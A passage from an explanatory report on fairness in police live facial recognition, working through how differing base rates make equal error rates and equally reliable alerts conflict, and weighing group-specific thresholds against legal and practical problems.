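Even with complete records, a force could not satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Two of them conflict in most real deployments. One requires an innocent person's risk of a false alert to be the same in every group. The other requires alerts to be equally reliable for every group, so that an officer has equal reason to trust them. If b is a group's base rate, then:

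False share of alerts = (1 − b) × FPIR ÷ [(1 − b) × FPIR + b × TPIR]

Suppose a million people from each of two groups walk past a camera with a TPIR of 90 per cent and an FPIR of 0.1 per cent for both groups. One person in 1,000 is on the watchlist in group A, and one in 10,000 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
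| False share of alerts | 53% | 92% |

The error rates are equal, but an alert for someone in group B is much less reliable. To bring the share of group B's alerts that are false down to group A's 53 per cent, the force would have to cut group B's FPIR to about a tenth of group A's. It could also let the system miss 91 per cent of the wanted people in group A, but that would help nobody and only make group A's alerts as unreliable as group B's.

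*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result, which researchers developed for tools that predict reoffending. If base rates differ, a system cannot have equal false positive rates, equal miss rates and equally reliable predictions for all groups unless its predictions are perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that equal error rates also conflict with giving every group the same average score when base rates differ. In the example, equal error rates produce about 1,900 alerts for group A and about 1,090 for group B.

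Idemia's algorithm achieved perfect separation in the UK test, so the exception applied and the algorithm met both definitions at once. Better software can therefore remove the conflict, at least for photographs as good as those in the test.

Where the conflict remains, a force needs both measures. An officer can use the false share to judge how far to trust an alert, but it is a poor guide to the public's risk. If a force doubles the number of people from one group on its watchlist, and the people added are as likely to walk past as those already listed, true and false alerts for that group both roughly double. The false share then stays about the same, even though the system flags about twice as many innocent people.

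### Separate thresholds for each group

If one threshold produces unequal false positive rates, a force could in principle use different thresholds for different groups. In the UK test, thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for white men would have given similar FPIRs of 1.2 and 1.6 per cent. The tool would have found 98.0 per cent of the Black women on file and 99.3 per cent of the white men. Compared with using 0.85 for everyone, this would have cut the share of white men it missed from 3.0 to 0.7 per cent but raised their false positive rate from zero to 1.6 per cent.

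Somebody must first decide which group an unknown person belongs to, which is difficult in practice. An operator or software could guess from the photograph, but the worst program in *Gender Shades* mistook the sex of about a third of darker-skinned women. Some people also fit no category. Of the laboratory's 401 volunteers, 24 had mixed or other backgrounds and were not included in any of the six groups.

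Separate thresholds are legally difficult because the force would be deliberately treating people differently because of their race or sex. Vemury and Howard noted in 2022 that rules in effect or under discussion in the EU, the United States, Australia and the UK generally prohibited demographic discrimination or required tests for unequal performance. A court might see separate thresholds as a remedy for discrimination or as discrimination. The ISO standard recommends using one threshold for all groups when measuring differences between them, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

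A single threshold strict enough to protect the worst-affected group avoids both difficulties, but it can leave a different inequality. Essex Police, whose live cameras had produced one wrong alert in 61, paused its deployments in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, a threshold that prevented false identifications of Black people made the system miss wanted people from other groups more often. Black people on the watchlist were therefore more likely to be identified than others on it, a difference that measuring only false positives would not have revealed.
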